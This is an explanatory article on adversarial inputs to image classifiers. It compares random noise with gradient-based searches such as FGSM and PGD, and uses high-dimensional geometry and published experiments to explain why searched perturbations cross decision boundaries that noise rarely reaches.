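# Random noise and iterated search as ways of finding adversarial inputs to neural networks

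## Adversarial inputs and the kinds of feedback a search can use

An adversarial input is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. People usually make one by slightly changing an input that the model gets right. The best-known cases are photographs. In an example from the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, an image classifier correctly labels a picture of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, it labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. The subject began in computer security, where people have a reason to look for inputs that fool spam filters and malware detectors.

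The same classifiers tolerate much larger changes when those changes are random. Random speckle strong enough for anyone to see usually leaves a photograph's label unchanged. A classifier can therefore look very stable or very fragile on the same picture, depending on how somebody searches for its mistakes.

### The 2013 discovery

The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the earliest known cases of adversarial inputs to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and to 2004, when two groups produced them for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two other groups independently found an effective general method, which treats the search as an optimization problem and follows gradients. Biggio and colleagues applied it to linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied it to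 deep networks for image recognition and gave the inputs their usual name, "adversarial examples".

Their formulation is short. Take an image x, a classifier f and some wrong label t, and look for the smallest change r that produces that label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t,

where ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. The team solved this approximately with a standard optimizer and then compared the results with random noise of the same size. The test images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, when the optimizer chose it, produced an error rate of 100% on the network it was made for. Gaussian noise of 0.06 per pixel produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, against about 2% on clean images.

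The 100% success rate is less informative than the 0.06, because the optimizer's task was to find a change that flips the label, so it was almost bound to succeed. A change of 0.06 is about 15 of the 255 grey levels in a common image file. Noise has to be far larger to do comparable damage. With a standard deviation of 1, which is as wide as the whole range from black to white and about seventeen times the optimized change, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial inputs sit in "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. However, their noise figures are average error rates, so they don't show how well someone would do by drawing thousands of noise patterns for each digit and keeping any that worked.

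### The terms, on a single digit

Suppose the image is a handwritten 3. The computer stores it as a list x of 784 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here the ten digits. A neural network does this by computing ten scores, turning them into probabilities that add up to one, and returning the digit with the highest probability.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model has done on an input whose true class is known. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. If the true class is "3" and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights, step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss.

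The input gradient comes from the same calculation as the training gradient, but with the weights held fixed. It measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The resulting 784 numbers, one per pixel, give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes attacks on image classifiers as ordinary training applied to the input, where the attacker changes the picture to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. Any model that can be trained with gradients therefore also has gradients for an attacker to follow.

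Every 28-by-28 image corresponds to a point in a space with 784 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into ten regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where its answer changes from one class to another. An adversarial input made from the 3 is a point on the other side of the boundary. The size of the smallest perturbation that works is the distance from the 3 to the nearest part of the boundary.

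A large enough change would turn the 3 into a real 8, and then "8" would be the correct answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines an adversarial input as one that still resembles a valid input to a human. Since an optimizer can't include a human observer, researchers instead set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change they allow, as measured by a norm. Two common norms are the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel.

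The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two changes differently. Brightening every pixel of the 3 by 0.06 has an L-infinity size of 0.06 and an L2 size of 0.06 × √784, or 1.68. Turning a single black pixel white has a size of 1 under both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller in L2 but about seventeen times larger in L-infinity, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. The usual budget for ImageNet, which has larger photographs, is 4/255 in L-infinity.

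A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong answer, such as classifying the 3 as an 8, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any of the nine wrong digits. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted problem is never harder.

### The same contrast on current networks

The gap that Szegedy and colleagues found between random and searched perturbations on small digit classifiers still appears in larger models a decade later. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of both on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a widely used image network. After ordinary training, the network labelled 94.85% of clean test images correctly. The team then drew 100 random perturbations for each image, uniformly from within 8/255. On images the network had labelled correctly, 97.64% of these perturbations left the label correct.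 Attacks that followed the input gradient for ten or twenty steps reduced accuracy to 0.01% or less.

The comparison favours the attacks in one way, because under an L-infinity budget an attack can change every pixel by the full limit, while uniform noise changes most pixels by less and has only about 58% of the Euclidean length. The benchmark also includes noise with a limit of 0.08, two and a half times 8/255, which more than makes up the difference, and 76% of those draws still left the answer right. The strongest set of attacks reduced accuracy to zero even on the largest network that Zhang and colleagues tested, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters that kept its correct answers under 99.3% of the noise draws within 8/255.

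Those networks had no defence. The most effective known defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It considerably narrows the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, but doesn't close it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. The most robust scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack with a budget of 8/255, while the average is 87.5% clean and 53.4% under attack. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists defended classifiers that score between 70% and 79% on clean images and between 39% and 54% under attack with half that budget.

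### Four levels of feedback

Someone looking for an adversarial input can run the target model on inputs they choose. Each run is a query, and queries differ in how much information they return.

| Feedback | What guides the search on the digit 3 | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the searcher adds noise and hopes | Random noise |
| Yes or no | Whether the model still answers "3" | Decision-based attack |
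| Scores | The ten probabilities | Score-based attack |
| Gradients | The ten probabilities and the 784 numbers of the input gradient | White-box or gradient-based attack |

Each of these levels gives the search much more information than the one before. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Even a few scores are much more useful, because they change even when the label does not. If a small change to the image lowers the probability of "3" from 0.90 to 0.88, the searcher knows that the change helped, whereas a yes-or-no answer would have stayed the same. A gradient gives that kind of information for all 784 pixels at once.

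The level of feedback a search can use depends on the attacker's access to the model. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, and NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. A model can return scores and labels in ordinary use, so attacks that need only these are black-box. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that attacks that use only labels deserve the most attention in practice, since deployed systems rarely reveal scores. Researchers use white-box attacks, which assume a great deal of access, mainly to find out how bad the worst case is.

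*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds transfer-based attacks to the list. In these, the attacker computes a perturbation using gradient feedback from a substitute model, then tries it on the target. Whether that feedback helps depends on how similar the two models are.

### Independent draws and sequential search

The table doesn't show how the searcher uses the answers. In random sampling, the searcher draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution and keeps any that succeeds. If scores are available, the searcher can instead keep the highest-scoring of N candidates, which is called best-of-N. In both cases, nothing the model returns improves the odds of the next draw. If each draw succeeds with probability p, then N draws succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the average wait for a success is 1/p draws. That is a hundred draws at p = 0.01 and a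 trillion at p = 10⁻¹².

In sequential search, each candidate depends on the results of earlier ones. Such a search may still use random numbers, for instance by taking a random step from the best input so far and keeping the step only if it helps. This differs from random sampling because each new step starts from the last input the search kept.

How much each query reveals is a separate question from whether the search uses that information to choose later candidates. In a guessing game, for example, someone picks a whole number from one to a million and answers each guess with "higher", "lower" or "correct". A player who halves the remaining range each time needs at most 20 guesses, while a player who ignores the replies and guesses at random from the full range needs a million on average. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) found in experiments on language models that extra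 output from the model reduced the number of queries for searches that adapted to it, but made no difference to searches that didn't use it.

About the simplest attack that uses only yes-or-no answers is to add noise in a random direction, increasing the amount until the label changes. This eventually works, but Brendel and colleagues point out that the resulting perturbations are plainly visible and orders of magnitude larger than those of the usual attacks. When the decision boundary is nearly flat, this size ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels, which is why it is so large for images.

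A sequential search can always ignore the feedback from its queries and draw at random, so it can find any failure that random sampling can. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* relies on this when it recommends using adversaries to test the worst case, because if someone trying to cause a failure cannot do it, randomness will not do it either. The disputed claim is that a search can also find, within a practical number of queries, failures that random sampling would essentially never find in any practical number of draws.

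Random noise is not harmless on every image. In the ResNet-18 results of Zhang and colleagues, about 2.4% of the draws changed a correct answer, but the changes were spread very unevenly across images. For roughly 90% of the images that the network had got right, at most one draw in the hundred changed the label. For about 5%, more than ten did. A hundred independent draws would therefore have broken at least a tenth of the images without any search, presumably those already close to the boundary. The claim that noise is essentially harmless is about the other nine tenths, and gradient attacks broke nearly all of those. A hundred draws per image are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand, which an afternoon of sampling would reveal, from one in a trillion.

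## Why random noise rarely crosses a nearby decision boundary

The easiest classifier to analyse has two classes and a flat decision boundary. It multiplies each pixel value in an image x by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get a total, w·x + b. It returns one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative, so the boundary is the set of images for which the total is zero. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and its direction is called the boundary's normal. The total changes fastest along the normal, so the input gradient lies along it too.

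Suppose an image lies at distance r from the boundary. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length r and points along the normal. Now add noise of length c × r at an angle θ to the normal. Only the part of the noise along the normal, which has length c × r × cos θ, brings the image closer to the boundary. The noise therefore crosses the boundary exactly when cos θ is at least 1/c.

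Noise ten times as long as the distance r to the boundary crosses it if the noise points within about 84 degrees of the normal, where the cosine is at least 0.1. In three dimensions, 45% of all directions meet this condition, but in the high-dimensional spaces of images, almost none do.

### How directions behave in many dimensions

A direction in d dimensions is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. In a uniformly random direction, all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, so the first axis can be aligned with the normal to the decision boundary. The first coordinate is then the cosine of the angle between the random direction and the normal. Its typical size is about 0.036 for a 784-pixel digit and about 0.0026 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which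 has 150,528 numbers, so random noise is very nearly perpendicular to the normal.

Larger cosines are possible, but their probability falls exponentially with d:

P(cos θ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−dt²/2).

For t up to about 0.7, a short proof bounds the probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least t with the normal. In a ball of radius 1, the points whose directions meet this condition form a cone, and the cone's share of the ball's volume is the probability. The cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²), centred a distance t along the normal. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the cone takes up at most (1 − t²)^(d/2) of the original ball, which is at most exp(−dt²/2). With t = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the smaller ball's radius is 0.995, but its volume is only about 2 ten-millionths of the original ball's.

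The bound overstates the probability somewhat. The table gives closer values for the first two rows and the bound itself for the third.

| Images | d | √d | Chance that noise of length 10r crosses | Length at which 1% of noise crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 28 | about 0.3% | 12r |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 55 | about 1 in 10⁸ | 24r |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 388 | below 10⁻³²⁶ | 167r |

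Since a typical cosine is 1/√d, noise has to be about √d times as long as r to cross the boundary regularly. At exactly √d times r, roughly one draw in six crosses. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves this √d factor for linear classifiers. It considers how large a sphere around an image can grow before a chosen share of its surface lies beyond the boundary.

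Drawing more noise patterns helps very little. Going from a hundred draws to a million only reduces the noise length needed to expect one success by about half. A search that uses the results of its earlier queries avoids this inefficiency. If a linear classifier outputs its total, d + 1 queries are enough to work out the normal exactly, by changing one pixel at a time.

The distribution of the noise also matters little. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that Gaussian noise and noise drawn uniformly from a cube both have nearly constant length in high dimensions, so they behave much like a vector of fixed length in a random direction.

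Crossings become rare only if r stays well above zero as d grows. Sutton and colleagues constructed an exception with two classes that each fill half of a ball, with no gap between the halves. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in the ball lie close to the flat face between the halves, at a distance that shrinks like 1/√d. The component of a random perturbation perpendicular to that face shrinks at the same rate, so the chance of crossing approaches a nonzero constant.

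### Searching within a random subspace

A perturbation can also be chosen partly at random and partly by search. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analysed this middle case in *Robustness of classifiers* by drawing m random directions and searching the m-dimensional subspace they span for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. With m = 1, only the sign and length of the noise are left to search over. If m equals the input dimension d, the search covers every direction, which is the ordinary worst case.

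For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation in the subspace that reaches the boundary has a length of about √(d/m) × r. The best direction is the projection of the unit normal onto the subspace. The squared length of this projection is a sum of m squares that average 1/d each, or about m/d. The cosine of the angle between the best direction and the normal is therefore about √(m/d), and dividing r by this cosine gives the length of the perturbation.

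If m is one hundredth of d, the factor is √100 = 10, whatever d is. On an ImageNet photograph, this means searching about 1,505 random directions out of 150,528, which reduces the required length from around 388r to 10r. The other 99% of the dimensions only reduce it from 10r to r. Most of the advantage of searching comes from a small fraction of the directions, because the required length is proportional to 1/√m, which falls fastest when m is small. A perturbation of 10r may still be too faint to notice on a complex photograph.

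The theorem holds with high probability over the choice of subspace, up to constants that don't depend on d. The squares of these constants lie between about 0.8 and 1.3 when m is at least 250. They are much looser for m = 1, since a single random direction can be almost perpendicular to the normal.

One demonstration used a subspace built from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", whose dimension m was 1/228 of the input dimension d. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network label the picture a pineapple. The subspace was not random in the theorem's sense, but the example shows that a search can succeed with far fewer dimensions than the input has.

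### Curved boundaries and real networks

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so the argument needs a limit on how much a boundary may bend. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measure bending by finding, at each point of the boundary between two classes, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The smallest radius among these balls, R, measures the boundary's sharpest bend, and the curvature is 1/R. R is infinite for a flat boundary.

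Their condition for the √(d/m) factor is that R be at least roughly 5 × (d/m) × r. A perturbation in the subspace travels about √(d/m) × r before it meets the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about s²/(2R). For the smallest R allowed and s = √(d/m) × r, the departure is about a tenth of r, too small to change the required length much. Under the condition, that length stays between 0.875 and 1.45 times its value for a flat boundary, apart from the constants already mentioned.

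The condition is much harder to meet for pure noise than for a subspace. For a subspace with m = d/100, R must be about 500 times r. For pure noise (m = 1) on a CIFAR-10 photograph, R must be more than 15,000 times r, and the looser constants for m = 1 raise the requirement much further. The proof is therefore weakest for pure noise, although the theorem gives only a sufficient condition and the factor might well hold without it.

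The team tested the formula on two small LeNet-type networks, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger VGG-type networks, for ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they computed the smallest perturbation they could find in a random subspace, divided it by the smallest they could find in the whole space, and compared the ratio with √(d/m). At m = d/4, the measured ratio was within 1% of the prediction on average. At m = d/100, it was 4% to 10% higher than predicted, so the measured factor was 10.4 to 11 instead of 10. Individual images varied more, especially on MNIST, where the standard deviation at m = d/100 was about a third of the prediction.

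They could not measure R in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries between different pairs of classes met. The curvature in these slices was low enough to satisfy the condition for subspaces of dimension as low as d/1000, but not for a single direction.

Slices through random directions may make a boundary look flatter than it is. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the closest boundary point around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the closest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on, for up to 50 directions. A single flat boundary could produce only one such direction, since moving at right angles to its normal never brings an image closer to it. Boundaries with other classes could add a few more, but not 50.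 The boundary must therefore bend considerably along the directions that an attack would find. Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature and found that the boundary curved notably more within the subspaces found by search than within random ones. The boundary is flatter in the directions that random noise takes, which is presumably why a formula for flat boundaries predicts the effects of noise as well as it does.

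### Large noise on real images

Sutton and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial attacks. They trained small networks to distinguish pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and attacked each image by moving it in a straight line along the input gradient computed at the original image until the label changed. They then multiplied the length of that perturbation by 2, 5 or 10 and tried 2,000 random perturbations up to the resulting length. An image counted as broken if any of the 2,000 changed its label. The figures below are for test images whose labels the attack had changed.

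| Networks | Noise up to 2 times longer | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST pairs (small pictures of clothing) | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Noise did worst on the largest images, as the theory predicts, but the flat-boundary formula can be badly wrong about the percentages for a particular network. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times longer than r should cross about once in 10⁸ draws, so 2,000 draws should break almost no images, but they broke 40%. The recorded distances to the boundary were probably too long, because a straight line along the first gradient usually misses the closest point of a curved boundary. If the true distance was about 60% of the recorded one, the formula would give roughly the observed result.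 On Fashion MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, the formula erred in the other direction. At 0.3% per draw, 2,000 draws of the longest noise should have broken about 99% of the images, but they broke 57%, so some of those boundaries must bend away from the image.

### From errors in noise to the distance of the boundary

The same geometry also works in reverse. If noise does cause a few errors, the boundary must be very close compared with the length of the noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked this out for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel. The part of such noise that lies along the normal is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, in any number of dimensions. The share of noisy copies that cross a flat boundary, μ, is then the probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds r/σ standard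 deviations. Solving for the distance gives

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.

Noise with σ = 0.1 added to a CIFAR-10 photograph has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. If the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, the formula puts an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original, about 24 times closer than the noisy copies. Most engineers would accept that error rate in heavy noise, yet it implies that a change too small to see can cause an error.

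To check the formula on real networks, the team found the noise level at which a network mislabeled 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used a many-step gradient attack to look for the closest error. Most of the results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. Networks with adversarial training differed most from the flat-boundary prediction, with boundaries farther away than their error rates in noise implied.

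For a clean image, the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error is an empirical finding, since a classifier could be right everywhere within some distance of the image and make all its errors further out. For the noisy copies, Ford and colleagues could use a theorem that holds for any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a share μ of the noisy copies get the wrong label, with μ below one half, then half of all the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given error rate, the errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The five networks they tested were already near this limit, so they could not have become much more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

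Measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is a test of a proposed defence that takes little compute. Ford and colleagues tried it on several published defences that later work had shown to be ineffective because they only made gradients hard to follow. None of them improved accuracy in noise either. The test can also miss a real improvement. An adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise, because its boundary was far from flat.

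The formula also shows that an image can keep its label under every noise draw and still be close to a decision boundary. In their ResNet-18 experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested each image with 100 noise draws of Euclidean length about 1. If none of them changes the label, the failure rate is probably below 3%, and a flat boundary must then lie at least 0.034 away. An attack with the same budget of 8/255 can move the image by up to 1.74. The test therefore cannot rule out a boundary between those two distances.

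Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moved the boundary moderately further away, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant drop in susceptibility and a large loss of accuracy. These results seem to conflict, but the teams measured different things. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as susceptible if any perturbation along the gradient direction, up to a Euclidean length of 5, succeeded. That limit is many times the usual budget, so a modest increase in distance would not have shown up in their figures.

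### Why the boundary is so close

This explains why noise must be so much longer than r to cross the boundary, but not why r is small. On the CIFAR-10 pairs of Sutton and colleagues, the average length of a successful perturbation ranged from 0.35 to 1.5, depending on the pair. Two images made of random pixels are about 23 apart, so a classifier would seem to have plenty of room to keep its boundary away from the photographs.

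Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard offered an early explanation, that adversarial inputs exist because classifiers are not flexible enough for their tasks. Their example uses images of either a vertical or a horizontal line, with every pixel very slightly brighter in the first class and very slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's orientation, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels. Its boundary is then extremely close to the images, because a faint change in overall brightness reverses the answer. A quadratic classifier that responds to orientation changes its answer only when the line visibly changes. This explanation doesn't easily apply to modern networks, which are flexible enough to learn orientation and far more. They might still use faint cues when those are sufficient for a good training score, but the cause would not be a lack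 of flexibility.

Other explanations for nearby errors are based on the geometry of high-dimensional space. In many such spaces, any region that holds at least half of the volume lies within a short distance of nearly every point. If errors, or other classes, take up enough of the space, few images can be far from them. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial dataset of points on two concentric spheres and showed that the error rate limits how far the average point can be from an error. Later theorems extended the argument to any classifier, provided that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images.

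Real photographs are not spread evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes to vary the dimension while keeping the content the same. As the resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the whole space, which makes the theorems' bounds too weak to rule out a robust classifier. Even so, adversarial inputs became easier to find at higher resolutions, on ordinary and defended networks alike. High dimension clearly matters, but the usual proof that it must matter doesn't apply to photographs. The paper leaves open whether the cause is how the geometry interacts with the data or the design of the networks.

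In 2026, Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary was only slightly further away along the later perpendicular directions they measured than along the first, and that the distance changed smoothly between them. The errors near an image therefore form a large connected region, rather than the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined. Random noise still misses this region because even a 50-dimensional subspace contains only about an eighth of the noise's length in 3,072 dimensions. However, the reported distances cover only the directions that reached a boundary before some pixel went outside its valid range, which on ordinary networks were as few as 40% of those sampled.

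Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined whole regions instead of the neighbourhood of one image. Each region contained all the images that a network assigns to one class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled each region by starting from images of random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. They estimated how many dimensions the samples filled, mainly with the participation ratio, which equals 1 if all the variation between samples lies along one direction, and d if it is spread equally over all d directions.

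For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. Most of the samples looked like pure noise to a person, although the network classified them with high confidence as a cat or a truck. The paper argues that a region that extends in nearly every direction must pass close to every image, including photographs of other classes.

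In tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different degrees of robustness, the more robust networks had regions with fewer effective dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust, and those regions were further from random starting images. In the networks with the fewest effective dimensions, a few samples began to look recognizably like dogs and horses. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances, but the networks ranked in much the same order.

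This evidence is partly circular. Each sample begins as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network needs only a tiny change before it becomes confident, the samples stay almost identical to that noise, which is enough to put their participation ratio near 3,072. A high ratio therefore partly reflects how close the region is. The ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, not the region's dimension in the strict sense. All these regions have the full 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust networks, because a network whose output varies continuously and which is confident about one image is also fairly confident about every image sufficiently near it.

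The comparison across networks is also a correlation. None of the 18 had been trained to reduce the participation ratio, so nobody knows whether reducing it would by itself move the boundary away. Salvatore and colleagues do have a simplified model in which the region is replaced by an ellipsoid that comes closer to a typical point as it extends into more dimensions. But even when the ellipsoid extends into every dimension, it lies about 7 units from a typical point, several times the size of the perturbations that fool real networks. The model therefore helps explain why regions come closer as they spread, but is much less help in explaining why they come as close as they do. It also leaves out training, so it cannot explain why a network trained only on photographs ends up with such widely spread regions.

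## Gradient attacks: one step compared with many

The decision boundaries of real networks are curved, so an input gradient computed at the original image becomes a worse guide further from that image. An attacker can take one large step anyway, or take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the one-step version. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then changes every pixel by the full perturbation budget ε:

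x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here L is the loss, y is the true class and ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, so a pixel gets brighter if that raises the loss and darker if it doesn't. This attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Keeping only the signs of the gradient is the best choice under an L-infinity budget if the loss is linear. The change in loss is then the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its gradient. Each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the attack should change every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. Under an L2 budget, the pixels share one total limit, and the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself.

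The reason this works is mostly arithmetic. If every weight in a linear classifier for 784-pixel digits has size 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.25 moves the classifier's total by 784 × 0.25 × 0.01, or 1.96, when the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total typically moves by √784 × 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.07. The two perturbations are the same size under both the L2 and L-infinity norms, but the aligned one has √784, or 28, times the effect. This is the same √d factor that separates noise from the shortest perturbation. If the weights differ in size, the ratio is somewhat lower but still grows with the square root of the dimension.

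Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linearity in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial inputs, and that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The usual guess at the time was that adversarial inputs came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

On a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s with a single linear layer, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. No other perturbation within that budget does more damage to that classifier. On all ten digits, the same budget gave error rates of 99.9% for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network called a maxout network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A convolutional version for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images. The budget for the digits was generous, since a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range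 from black to white and is easy to see, although people can still read the digits.

### Random signs as a control

The team also tried both kinds of perturbation as a defence. They trained maxout networks for MNIST on perturbed images and then attacked each network with FGSM.

| Perturbation added during training | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% |
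| Random choice of −ε or +ε at each pixel | 86.2% |
| FGSM perturbations, recomputed as the network changed | 17.9% |

Random signs are the closest control for FGSM, because both kinds of perturbation are corners of the same 784-dimensional cube. Training on random signs gave almost no protection. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that many noisy images are no harder for the network to classify than clean ones, and some are easier. Training on FGSM perturbations in effect selects the few noisy images that are hardest for the network to classify.

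The 17.9% may not hold for other attacks, because the network was trained and tested on the same one-step attack. Later work found that one-step training can produce networks that withstand only that attack.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), though "ascent" would be more accurate because the attack moves up the gradient of the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the usual test of a defence. Under an L-infinity budget, it works as follows.

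1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest value allowed. Do the same for pixels outside the valid range of brightness.
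4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If time allows, restart from another random point, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

As a formula, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where Π is the projection. Under an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that has become too long. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A pixel can reach its limit in four such steps or fewer, and the others leave room to reverse course where the gradient has changed sign.

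Projecting inside the loop can make an attack much more successful than projecting only at the end. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked image classifiers under a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes, and then added a second limit on the change to any single pixel value. In some settings, enforcing the second limit after every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping the finished perturbation. Clipping discards any change above the limit, whereas a search that meets the limit at each step can move that change to other pixel values.

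Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, treats the decision boundary as flat and moves the input to the nearest point on that estimated boundary. If a score f is positive for one class and negative for the other, the step is −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖². If the boundary is flat, the first step reaches it exactly. If it is curved, the step falls short or overshoots, so the attack computes the gradient at the new point and takes another step.

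Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, also from 2016, minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c × g(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation and g is the amount by which the true class's score still exceeds the best score of any other class. Once another class is ahead, g is zero. The attack tries several values of the constant c, which sets how much weight success has against size. It uses the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.999999 has an almost flat loss there, and the gradient can be too small to follow, but the raw scores still have a usable slope. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with this score difference in place of the usual loss. On their defended CIFAR-10 network, thirty steps with the score difference left 46.8% accuracy and twenty steps with the usual loss left 45.8%, so the choice hardly mattered in that case.

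### Why a few steps are enough

Finding the highest loss within a budget is hard in principle, because a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues examined those peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. In each run, the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps. The final values clustered closely, with no outliers.

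The runs ended at different points, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and their perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. Along a straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. The loss is therefore high in many places, and a search only needs to reach one of them.

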